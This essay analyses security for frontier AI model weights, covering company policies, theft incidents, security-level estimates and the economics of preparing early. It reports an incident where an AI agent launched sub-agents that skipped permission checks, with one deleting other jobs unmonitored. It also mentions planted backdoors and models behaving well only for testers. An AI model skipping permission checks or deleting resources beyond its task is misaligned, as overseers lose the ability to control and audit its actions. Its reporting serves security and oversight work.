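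Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams make a strong argument that stealing the weights would not make anyone, including people backed by the most capable states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4 security. That seems too low, because a model that could automate AI research would probably attract the top-priority operations that only SL5 is meant to stop.

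In its own plan for the same threshold, Anthropic promises research projects on extreme security, comprehensive records of its AI development work, and regular risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews, but it doesn't name a security level.

Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. It says the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It is also unclear how much protection the world lost, because the old promise referred to an ASL-4 standard that Anthropic had never published.

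But the old policy gave security teams a strong argument for funding slow projects. They could tell the company's leaders that without ASL-4, the company would have to stop work on its best model. The new public goals put much less pressure on leaders. Anthropic intends the goals to be ambitious and will grade its own progress, but says they are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make the strong argument described above. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good. Both promises depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell. They also have the same timing problem as the old thresholds,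 because the company will still need years to build the protection after either condition is met.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in May it changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, still has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations and the company's own roadmap.

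The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects a developer to act on an obvious danger that the wording misses. That may be a reasonable way to run a company, but it makes thresholds even less useful for scheduling construction, because the date may move.

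Thresholds can still delay a release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. But holding back a release does little to prevent theft, because the weights are already on the company's servers. The same article describes an Anthropic model, known only as Model 2, that appears to be more capable than the company's best released model. Spies would probably want it more than any model Anthropic sells. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 but uses it heavily for coding and other internal work.

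### What companies had built by 2025

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. She said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL3 doesn't allow, though she expected them to phase this out.

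Thiergart's estimate was informal. She co-led the SL5 Task Force, so she had unusually good access, but she also had an interest in persuading people that security needed more work. Still, nothing the companies said publicly at the time suggests her estimate was far off.

Anthropic's announcement that month fits her estimate. On May 22, 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time, as a precaution for the release of Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic training make dangerous weapons.

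Eight days earlier, in a revision it called minor, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security was supposed to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a highly skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and all sophisticated insiders whether or not a state was involved.

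Anthropic's change to ASL-3 matters for comparisons with RAND's scale. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. The timing also looks bad, since Anthropic relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. A more charitable reading is that the company noticed it was about to promise something it couldn't deliver and corrected the wording in public.

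The ASL-3 controls were substantial. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and to grant direct access only temporarily and with a colleague's approval. Company computers would run only approved software. The security team would plant fake model weights to catch intruders, and inspectors would sweep the offices for listening devices. Many of these measures were already in place when the plan came out.

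ASL-3 also gives a rare measurement of how long this kind of work takes. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months later. It might have moved faster if a dangerous model had arrived sooner, and it was also running a business. On the other hand, none of the published measures required a new chip or a shielded building.

Anthropic regards the episode as a success for its policy, because the approaching threshold made many departments cooperate on a deadline. I think it was a success, because the company started preparing well before its tests raised concerns and had the protections ready when it needed them. A threshold can work if a company starts early enough, which for SL5 means years earlier.

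### The theft from Google

Thiergart's main example of a real failure came from Google, which many in the industry regard as a leader in security. A Google engineer took more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and the systems that run them.

US prosecutors charged the engineer, Linwei Ding, in March 2024. According to the indictment, he spent about a year copying material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

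Ding took designs and software documents, which were so small that a limit on outgoing data would have done little to stop him. But the case is a good test of how well a leading company could handle an insider with legitimate access. His methods were very simple and didn't require unknown software flaws or stolen passwords. The two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard would have made the badge trick harder, although two cooperating colleagues could still defeat the rule.

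The conviction may deter others, but it came more than two years after the last uploads, and imprisoning a thief can't undo a foreign company's access to stolen information.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed recent account of a developer's security, in a 186-page report on the risks from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, summarizes the report's appendix on model weights. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers.

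The company listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, physical security keys, and hourly logins for staff with the most powerful cloud accounts. Others restrict where staff can store data, divide the network into separate parts, and monitor for unusual activity. These are good measures, and the first two appear in much stricter forms at SL4 and SL5.

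It is hard to tell how strict Anthropic's versions are, because the company removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public report and did not identify the six. If one caveat applies to the limit on outgoing data, that limit might be much weaker than it sounds, since a forgotten exception for one busy connection could be enough to let an attacker steal a model's weights.

Anthropic also expects securing its weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security, so attackers have more targets. Its models are improving faster than its defences. And as Anthropic gets better at stopping people from copying a model's abilities through ordinary use, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

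In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use several Anthropic models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. But the company learned about it from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had missed a fairly simple misuse of a key.

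The other incident involved an AI system acting as an insider. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent followed outdated instructions and started more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company's monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no records that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

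An agent that makes this mistake is not trying to steal anything, but the same gap would have helped one that wanted to copy the weights. SL5 is supposed to contain agents as well as people.

This is Anthropic's own account, and it covers events only up to July 15. The trust that oversees the company could ask for an outside review of the report but hadn't done so. Still, a company has little reason to invent weaknesses, so its admission about state attackers is stronger evidence than a claim of strong security would have been.

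### Other evidence from late 2026

In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao adds in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that they can be fixed.

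A company usually keeps its most sensitive systems apart from the ones that outsiders can reach, so the break-in doesn't show that three people could have stolen OpenAI's weights. It is still worrying, because SL3 is supposed to withstand ten experienced professionals, and Hacktron's team was much smaller. The break-in also supports Nevo's point that attackers benefit quickly from new AI models, though in this case the defender benefited too.

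The companies have put more effort into protecting their offices and staff. According to Constantin, summarising Financial Times reporting, OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and hired a long-serving FBI agent in August 2025 to run corporate security. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior executives need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff.

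Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. The Financial Times' examples of espionage included a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

The most direct evidence about security levels came on December 4, again from the Financial Times. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report, in which two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic said both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought they could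 do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic disputed the report's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because reviewers who can't inspect a system may miss defences that the company keeps secret. But they may also miss weaknesses that the company hasn't found or disclosed, so the lack of access makes the result less certain without showing that it is too pessimistic. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report.

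The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic had already said in August that its protections weren't designed to stop the strongest state attackers or sophisticated insiders. The remaining question is whether Anthropic is slightly above or below SL3, which makes little difference for a company that needs SL5.

Thiergart's estimate and the Financial Times report, about 18 months apart, suggest that leading developers went from between SL2 and SL3 to roughly SL3, a gain of less than one level. If they gained a full level every 18 months from now on, they would reach SL5 at the end of 2029. That is about a year and a half later than the three-year goal Thiergart gave in May 2025, and at the end of the 2028-to-2029 range that the SL5 Task Force adopted in 2026.

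I wouldn't rely much on that calculation. Different people made the two judgements, and neither published a measurement. The higher levels also require chips, buildings and isolated networks that SL3 doesn't, so progress up to SL3 is a poor guide to progress beyond it.

### Has the slow work begun?

Some of this work has started, mostly at the planning stage. Anthropic's public roadmap is the best evidence from a developer. Besides the isolated-network prototype and the list of controls that came out of it, Anthropic added two areas in October 2026 to the security goals it hopes to reach by July 2027. These are the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines. Machine security matters more when a company runs its models directly on dedicated servers. Anthropic said it added both because its own data centres are growing.

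This is encouraging, but Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether the new data centres will have shielding or leave room for it. Its overall goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that outsiders can't see, so it could meet that goal and still leave out the slowest and most expensive ones.

Other projects may help with parts of SL5. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. This would address the kind of gap that let the job-deleting agent go unnoticed. Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. As part of that work, it began cryptographically signing all its internal model traffic, which has revealed one rare and harmless fault. The prototype mainly defends against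 tampering and wouldn't stop someone from copying the weights.

Anthropic's public goals don't mention asking chipmakers for accelerators that can protect themselves from their host computers. It may have asked privately, since it removes sensitive details from its public roadmap. If it hasn't asked, it is probably too late to get this protection into the next generation of chips.

The other companies have published less that is relevant to long-lead work. OpenAI has hired people from the CIA and FBI who could help it design a vetting programme, but that doesn't show it has started one as thorough as SL5 requires. The SL5 Task Force has begun revising its draft standard, and RAND has a design for a facility that runs finished models. Developers can use these documents to decide what to order, but they still have to place the orders.

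Governments have done more to make companies describe their security than to help them build it. The security partnerships the White House ordered in June 2026 could eventually help with vetting, but the national programme Nevo proposed would go much further.

GovAI notes that company safety policies served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The Californian law, in force since the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a policy that includes how they protect unreleased weights. The EU's law requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on.

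These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy, and they could become stronger as regulators decide what counts as adequate. But California's law lets each company choose its own level of protection. A developer can comply by publishing a policy that promises security against top state attackers once a dangerous capability appears, even if it hasn't reserved a site or spoken to a chipmaker.

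## Why pay for security before knowing whether it will be needed?

A developer that hasn't reserved a site or spoken to a chipmaker can fairly point out that nobody has shown it will ever need SL5. Perhaps no state will ever spend a billion dollars trying to steal its models. The case for starting anyway has four premises:

1. Lead time is longer than warning time, so a company that waits for convincing evidence will finish too late.
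2. Nobody can undo the loss of model weights.
3. Preparing for SL5 costs far less than the loss it could prevent.
4. A company that prepares doesn't have to activate.

If all four are true, developers should start preparing while the need is still uncertain. They would be paying for option value, the value of being able to make a choice later, whether or not they make it.

The SL5 Task Force and Nevo both describe the goal as having the option of strong security. Thiergart and colleagues write that the task force's mission is to "create the optionality for frontier AI labs to reach Security Level ...", and that keeping the 2028 or 2029 date open "requires starting now". In an essay for IFP, Nevo calls for "optionality for securing AI systems even from the most capable nation states", and adds that this "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". Nevo leaves open whether AI companies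 would activate the protections themselves or a government agency would do so after receiving a system from a company.

The second premise is the firmest, because a company can't recall a copied file. A stolen model loses some of its value as better ones appear, but one that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so years later. The first premise has reasonable support, since most estimates of the lead time run from two to five years and the early alarm described above would give 21 to 32 months of warning. The third depends on the numbers, and the fourth is true in principle, because a company can own a shielded building without making anyone work in it.

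### How large the loss has to be

Suppose preparing costs c, and the company has a probability p of eventually needing SL5. If it waits for proof, it will be unprotected for a while after the need arises and should expect to lose H in that time. Preparing early prevents a share e of that loss.

| | Company never needs SL5 | Company needs SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | c | c + (1 − e)H |
| Wait for proof | 0 | c + H |

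The daily costs of activation don't appear in the table. Either policy leads the company to activate SL5 once it needs it, so those costs cancel. (They don't cancel exactly, because a prepared company activates sooner and pays them for longer.)

Preparing now has an expected cost of c + p(1 − e)H, and waiting has an expected cost of pc + pH. Preparing is therefore cheaper when

c(1 − p) < p × e × H

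The left side is the expected waste. It contains 1 − p because the money is wasted only if the need never comes. If the need does come, the company would have had to buy the same things later. The right side is the expected loss that early preparation prevents.

Suppose the cost is $20 billion, at the low end of the "tens of billions" that Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to need, and e is 0.5. If the chance of needing SL5 is 20 percent, preparing is worthwhile when H is more than $160 billion. If the chance is 5 percent, H must be more than $760 billion.

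A value of 0.5 for e seems reasonable, because even SL5 might fail and the work might finish late. If the work has a 70 percent chance of finishing on time and would then prevent 70 percent of the loss, e is 0.49.

The $20 billion figure may be too high. Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on things the company would have bought anyway, such as chips and power, and c should include only the extra cost of making the data centre secure. Any figure for that extra cost is a guess for now, but if it were $2 billion, the two thresholds would fall to $16 billion and $76 billion.

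H is even harder to estimate, because it combines the chance of a theft with the harm it would do. Suppose a company is unprotected for 18 months and has a 2 percent chance each month of having its weights stolen. The chance of a theft over that period is about 30 percent. A theft would then have to do about $525 billion of damage for H to reach $160 billion, and about $2.5 trillion for H to reach $760 billion.

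Such losses are conceivable if the model can automate AI research or help win a war, but hard to believe if it is only a slightly better chatbot. Nevo cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add around $7 trillion to world output. That figure suggests the stakes for AI as a whole, but it is little help in estimating the damage from one theft.

A company could also stop work on the model until its protection was ready. H would then be mainly the cost of the pause. If pausing cost $100 billion a year, an 18-month pause would cost $150 billion, just short of the first threshold.

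If warning time is at least as long as lead time, there is no unprotected period (H is zero), and waiting is the better policy unless the need is certain. But a company can't rely on the average warning time. Suppose it needs 36 months to build and has an equal chance of getting 12 months' warning or 60. The average is 36 months, but with 12 months' warning the company would finish 24 months late, and having 24 months to spare in the other case wouldn't make up for that. The more uncertain the warning time is, the more often a company will finish late.

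### Upkeep and obsolescence

A company also has to maintain what it has prepared. Guards need paying, staff need vetting again, and equipment ages. Suppose upkeep costs $1 billion a year for the five years before it becomes clear whether the company needs SL5. Suppose too that half of what it bought is out of date by then, so it has to buy that half again.

| Chance of needing SL5 | Loss needed to justify preparing | With upkeep | With upkeep and obsolescence |
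|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 billion | $60 billion | $80 billion |
| 20% | $160 billion | $210 billion | $230 billion |
| 5% | $760 billion | $960 billion | $980 billion |

Upkeep raises the threshold however likely the need is. Replacement costs matter much less when the need is unlikely, because the company will probably never have to replace anything.

Obsolescence is more serious when replacements take a long time. If the outdated half includes the chips, the company may have to wait years for new ones, which removes much of the benefit of starting early. Cutting e from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles every figure in the table. It therefore makes sense to buy things that age slowly, such as a grid connection, early, and to be much more careful about buying chips that will be two generations old when the company needs them.

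### Why economists often recommend waiting

Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, and much of their advice is to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when the value of preserving it is uncertain. People can develop it later, but can't turn it back into wilderness afterward. If they may learn more about its value, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

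Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* applies this to companies, where the irreversible step is usually spending the money. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion and has an equal chance of being worth $16 billion or $6 billion. Building it now brings an expected profit of $1 billion, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours going ahead. But if the owner can wait a year to learn the factory's value, and build only if it is $16 billion, the expected profit is $3 billion, ignoring interest and a year's lost income. With even moderate uncertainty, a project may have to be worth twice its cost before investing is better than waiting.

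Spending on shielding and security testing is irreversible in the same way, because the money can't be recovered. A company that waits may learn that it doesn't need them. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule of investing only when deferring a project costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The SL5 formula is a simple case of that rule, in which deferring costs p × e × H and the information is worth c(1 − p), the expected waste it lets the company avoid.

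Waiting has this value only if it produces information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that if ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay". A company that waits will learn how capable the next models are, but it won't learn how much shielding adds to the cost of a data centre, or how badly an isolated network slows research, until somebody builds and tests them. A small early project is more informative about those questions than waiting.

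Pindyck (2006) points out in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that environmental policy usually involves two kinds of irreversibility, with opposite implications for when to act. A power company can't get back the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to act early. SL5 involves the same conflict, because a company can't recover the money it spends on security or the weights once they are stolen.

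Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that in environmental policy the sunk cost often has a larger effect than the irreversible harm, so irreversible harm does not by itself settle whether to act early. But a year's delay in climate policy adds only a little to the gas already in the air, while one successful theft can take the whole model. Sims also studies irreversible damage with a tipping point, which is a closer comparison to theft.

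### When long delays reverse the advice

The factory owner in the example could wait because building was instantaneous. Standard theory likewise assumes that a project "comes on line immediately after the decision to invest" (Marmer and Slade, 2018, *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*), but SL5 takes time to build.

Suppose instead that the factory takes three years to build and earns all its profit in the fourth year from now. If the owner waits a year for better information, the factory will be finished just as the profits end, so waiting is worth nothing. Starting today is still worth $1 billion on average, because the factory will be ready in time.

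Bar-Ilan and Strange developed this idea in their 1996 paper *Investment Lags*. They model a firm deciding when to enter a market where the price moves unpredictably. The firm earns nothing until some years after it decides to enter, and it can abandon the project at the end of that period if the price has fallen too far. More uncertainty makes both very high and very low prices more likely. Only a firm that has already started can profit from the very high prices, and it can limit its losses from the very low ones by abandoning the project. Greater uncertainty can therefore be a reason to start sooner.

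The original numbers overstated this effect. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that Bar-Ilan and Strange had confused the price's yearly volatility with its spread over the whole delay, which affected all their numerical results. In Sødal's recalculation, a firm with a running cost of 1 should enter at a price of 1.025 if there is no uncertainty. With volatility of about 14 percent a year, the entry price rises to 1.312 if production can start at once, but only to 1.151 if there is a six-year delay. With volatility of about 71 percent, it is 2.221 with no delay and 1.031 with a six-year delay.

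With the six-year delay, the firm should accept a lower price for investing when uncertainty is very high than when it is moderate, but never a lower price than it would accept under certainty. Sødal concluded that uncertainty can push the entry price below that level only under less realistic conditions than Bar-Ilan and Strange had claimed. At the moderate uncertainty where they had found their strongest result, the delay would have to be more than 12 years. In Sødal's corrected example, a long delay removes most of the reason to wait, but uncertainty still doesn't justify a project that would otherwise lose money.

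Some evidence suggests that real companies behave this way. Marmer and Slade studied when American copper mines opened between 1835 and 1986, using data on 441 mines. A mine's smelter or leaching plant takes years to build and fixes the scale of the project in advance, but the owner can still postpone the opening if copper prices fall. For many mines, greater uncertainty about prices made owners willing to go ahead at a lower price. Marmer and Slade had to use rough substitutes for some measurements because the data cover 150 years. Studies of quicker decisions, such as drilling an oil well, have tended to find that uncertainty discourages investment.

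A later theoretical paper, *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008), also finds that the length of the delay matters. Uncertainty discourages investment when delays are short. When delays are long enough, a little uncertainty encourages investment and a lot discourages it. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in Sødal's table, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact shape of the relationship.

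Several of the conditions behind these results apply to SL5. The delay is long, so a company that hasn't started can't respond quickly to bad news. A company that prepares can still decide at the end not to activate SL5, so it can't lose much more than it spent on preparing. How much it loses depends on what it can reuse. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that the usual advice to wait can be wrong if a project is sufficiently reversible or its value is growing fast enough. A reserved grid connection is fairly reversible because an ordinary data centre can use it, but foil installed inside a wall is not.

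Other conditions don't fit the protection of model weights well. A mine owner can check the copper price every morning and wait to invest until it is high enough. Developers have no similar daily measure of the risk of losing model weights, and a jump in AI ability could raise that risk suddenly. The firms in the models by Bar-Ilan and Strange commit their money at the start, while a developer can spread much of the spending over several years. A mine owner also collects the profit from a successful mine, while much of the benefit of protecting dangerous weights may go to people outside the company.

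The economics supports the general claim that long delays weaken the case for waiting, but it can't be used to determine how likely the need for security must be before a developer starts work.

### Buying the slow, cheap parts first

A company can pay for security in steps instead of committing to spend either $20 billion or nothing. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) studies projects where the owner pays this way and can change the plan as new information arrives. Each payment keeps the project moving and buys the right to decide whether to make the next one.

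Suppose a company with an H of $300 billion prepares for SL5 in two stages. The first costs $1 billion and shortens the eventual delay enough to prevent 20 percent of the loss. It might include chip requirements, building designs, a site with power and the first round of vetting. The second costs $19 billion and prevents another 30 percent.

| What the company buys | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Worth buying if the chance of needing SL5 is above |
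|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | $1 billion | 20% | 1.6% |
| Second stage, after the first | $19 billion | 30% | 17% |
| Both together, with no choice in between | $20 billion | 50% | 12% |

If the chance of needing SL5 is 5 percent, the whole programme isn't worth the money, and a board that considered it as a single proposal would rightly reject it. But the board would also be rejecting the first stage, which easily pays for itself. Proposals for SL5 should therefore price each stage separately.

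Doing the cheap items first and the expensive ones later works only because the cheap ones, such as a list of requirements for a chipmaker, remove a lot of delay. Many early items would also be useful if the company never activated SL5. Better vetting helps against ordinary corporate spies, for example, and a site with power is valuable to any AI company. A second set of accelerators for an isolated network is expensive and becomes outdated quickly, so it belongs near the end.

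Nevo's proposal for a national programme follows a similar order. The feasibility study would check whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted, and work out the building requirements and legal powers. The pilot sites would then test the technology, train people and solve design problems before the government committed tens of billions. Each step would make the estimates of c and e more reliable, so the government would decide on the most expensive step with much better information than anyone has at the end of 2026.

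A drawback of staging is that it makes delay easy. Marmer and Slade note that in models like Majd and Pindyck's, where the owner can freely change plans along the way, uncertainty makes people more reluctant to proceed. A company could buy the first stage and then put off the second every year because more information is always about to arrive. It could reduce this risk by writing down in advance what evidence would trigger the next payment. It would have to set that trigger early enough, since the second stage still takes years to build.

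### Why a company may refuse an option that society should buy

So far, H has included everyone's losses from a theft, but a company's calculation includes only what the company itself would lose. If a stolen model helped an enemy state in a war, most of the damage would fall on people who had never done business with the developer. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality.

If the company bears a share s of the loss, it will prepare only when

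c(1 − p) < p × e × s × H

Suppose the company bears a tenth of the loss. With the original $20 billion programme and a 20 percent chance of needing it, the company will refuse to pay unless the total loss would exceed $1.6 trillion, while society should want the programme if the loss would exceed $160 billion. For any loss between those figures, refusing can be sensible for shareholders but bad for everyone else. The company's share is also likely to be smallest for the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth.

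Nevo gives an example in which the company's share is close to zero. A foreign state plants a hidden backdoor in an AI system and saves it for a war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to spend heavily on finding it.

Other industries have had the same problem. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American systems for making companies follow security standards. One covered chemical plants with especially dangerous materials. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of such plants, and a plant's owner would bear only part of the harm from an attack.

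AI companies have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable assets, and they have plenty of money and skilled staff. This probably explains why they defend themselves reasonably well against criminals. But a company can survive a rival stealing its lead, and may decide that the last and most expensive level of protection isn't worth buying.

Competition makes this worse. Nevo warns that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't do the same. In a hypothetical market with two equal developers, preparing would cost each $20 billion and save each $25 billion in expected losses, so each would gain $5 billion if both prepared. But if only one prepared, it would also lose $30 billion of business to the other and end up $25 billion worse off. A developer that expects its rival to hold back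 will therefore hold back too. If it expects its rival to prepare, it still does better by holding back and taking the rival's business.

Fear of falling behind rivals better explains a refusal to activate the security measures than a refusal to prepare them. Activation slows research every day, whereas the first stage of preparation takes a small team and perhaps a billion dollars over several years. A company that spends tens of billions on data centres can't plausibly claim that asking for better chips would make it lose the race. Fear of rivals is a more convincing excuse for postponing the later stages.

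The benefit of one company's security also depends on its rivals' security. If four developers have equally capable models and only one reaches SL5, a state can steal from one of the other three. The secure developer keeps its own secrets, but the public is much less protected than if all four were secure. Mitch and colleagues describe a similar problem in the electricity grid, where one utility that invests too little can endanger the whole network. Public money for a single developer might therefore achieve very little unless others near the frontier also improve their security.

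### Public money and common rules

A government can pay to have security ready in case it is needed, even when no single company wants to. Under Nevo's proposal, the government would own the full-scale SL5 facilities, and companies would help run them through arrangements like those at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo also suggests that the government consider building reserves of critical AI components for sudden needs, comparable to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil stock. However, accelerators lose their value much faster than oil does.

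A shared facility could be a better investment than a private one. If each of four developers has a 5 percent chance of needing it, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least one will need it is about 19 percent. At that probability, the loss needed to justify a $20 billion facility falls from $760 billion to about $176 billion. But the chances probably aren't independent, because leading developers tend to reach new abilities within months of each other. All four might then need the facility at once, and it might have room for only one.

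Public money doesn't stop rivals from undercutting a careful company, and for that they need common rules. Mitch and colleagues set out four approaches.

| Approach | Likely security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Developers must meet security standards to sell AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Varies |
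| An industry body certifies companies that meet its own standards | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Under the first approach, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, test their defences, and fine them or suspend their operations if they broke the rules. The second depends on how much a company wants government contracts. The third resembles the system that card companies created to protect payment data. In the fourth, the government might share intelligence and let companies use its vetting programmes and attack teams.

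The ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. They also found too little public data on the seven existing systems to establish which had produced the best security.

They don't recommend a single approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be and how much companies will do on their own. If the danger comes from top state attackers and most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the argument for SL5 supports the first approach. It is the only one of the four designed to cover every high-risk developer, and the only one they rate as capable of defending against states. It would also place a heavy burden on developers, which could make it harder for small companies to compete and might help foreign developers that face weaker rules.

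A legal requirement would also take time to establish. In 1965, a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. Congress made such standards enforceable only in 2005, after an even larger blackout in 2003. Once rules exist, the government has to maintain and enforce them. The number of investigators enforcing the rules on American health records fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose substantially. The chemical plant programme went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and its legal authority expired in 2023.

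If a law required SL5 only after a model crossed a capability threshold, developers would start the slow work as late as they do under their own policies. A law could instead require them to complete the first stage by a fixed date, with the power and shielding plans open to inspection, and leave the decision about activation for later. In the meantime, research agencies could fund the parts that every developer would need. Nevo considers such projects worth doing even without a national programme.

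## Would learning how hard alignment is change the decision?

A board might accept this arithmetic and still want to wait until it knows how hard advanced AI is to align. If alignment turns out to be easy, perhaps the company could do without the shielded building and the strict vetting.

In decision theory, evidence is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. A doctor who would operate whatever a scan showed has no reason to delay the operation for the scan. To calculate what an answer is worth, one takes the benefit of the best choice under each possible answer, averages those benefits by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the average benefit of the best single choice made without knowing the answer. The result is zero when the same choice is best under every answer.

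Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possible difficulty of alignment into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed scale based on which technique would be enough. At levels 1 to 3, training methods already in use are enough. From level 4, a model may behave well only because it has learned what its testers want to see, so developers need better ways to supervise it and, at higher levels, to inspect its internal workings. From level 8, dangerous behaviour emerges too suddenly for experiments to help, so researchers need a theory in advance. At level 10, alignment is impossible.

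### What a theft would do in each case

If alignment is easy, a thief can remove a stolen model's safety training and use the same easy methods to make it serve their own purposes. Martin notes that the danger of people misusing an aligned model doesn't depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse is a relatively bigger problem when alignment is easy. Anthropic lists intentional misuse and shifts in international power among the main dangers left in its optimistic scenario, and a stolen model could contribute to both. The total loss would probably be smaller than in the harder cases, since the model wouldn't also escape the thief's control.

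If alignment is hard but solvable, security mainly protects the time needed to solve it. If a developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival and needs eight months of extra alignment work before it can safely build its next model, it can do the work and still be ahead. If the rival steals the weights and the lead shrinks to three months, the developer has to skip most of the work or fall behind. The rival also then has an incompletely aligned model, and probably lacks the tools and notes needed to finish aligning it.

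Security also uses some of that time. If SL5 slows research by 20 percent, the eight months become ten, which still fits inside the lead. If it slows research by 40 percent, they become more than 13, and the developer runs out of time even if nobody steals anything. This risk is a good reason to measure the slowdown before activating SL5, but it doesn't justify delaying preparation.

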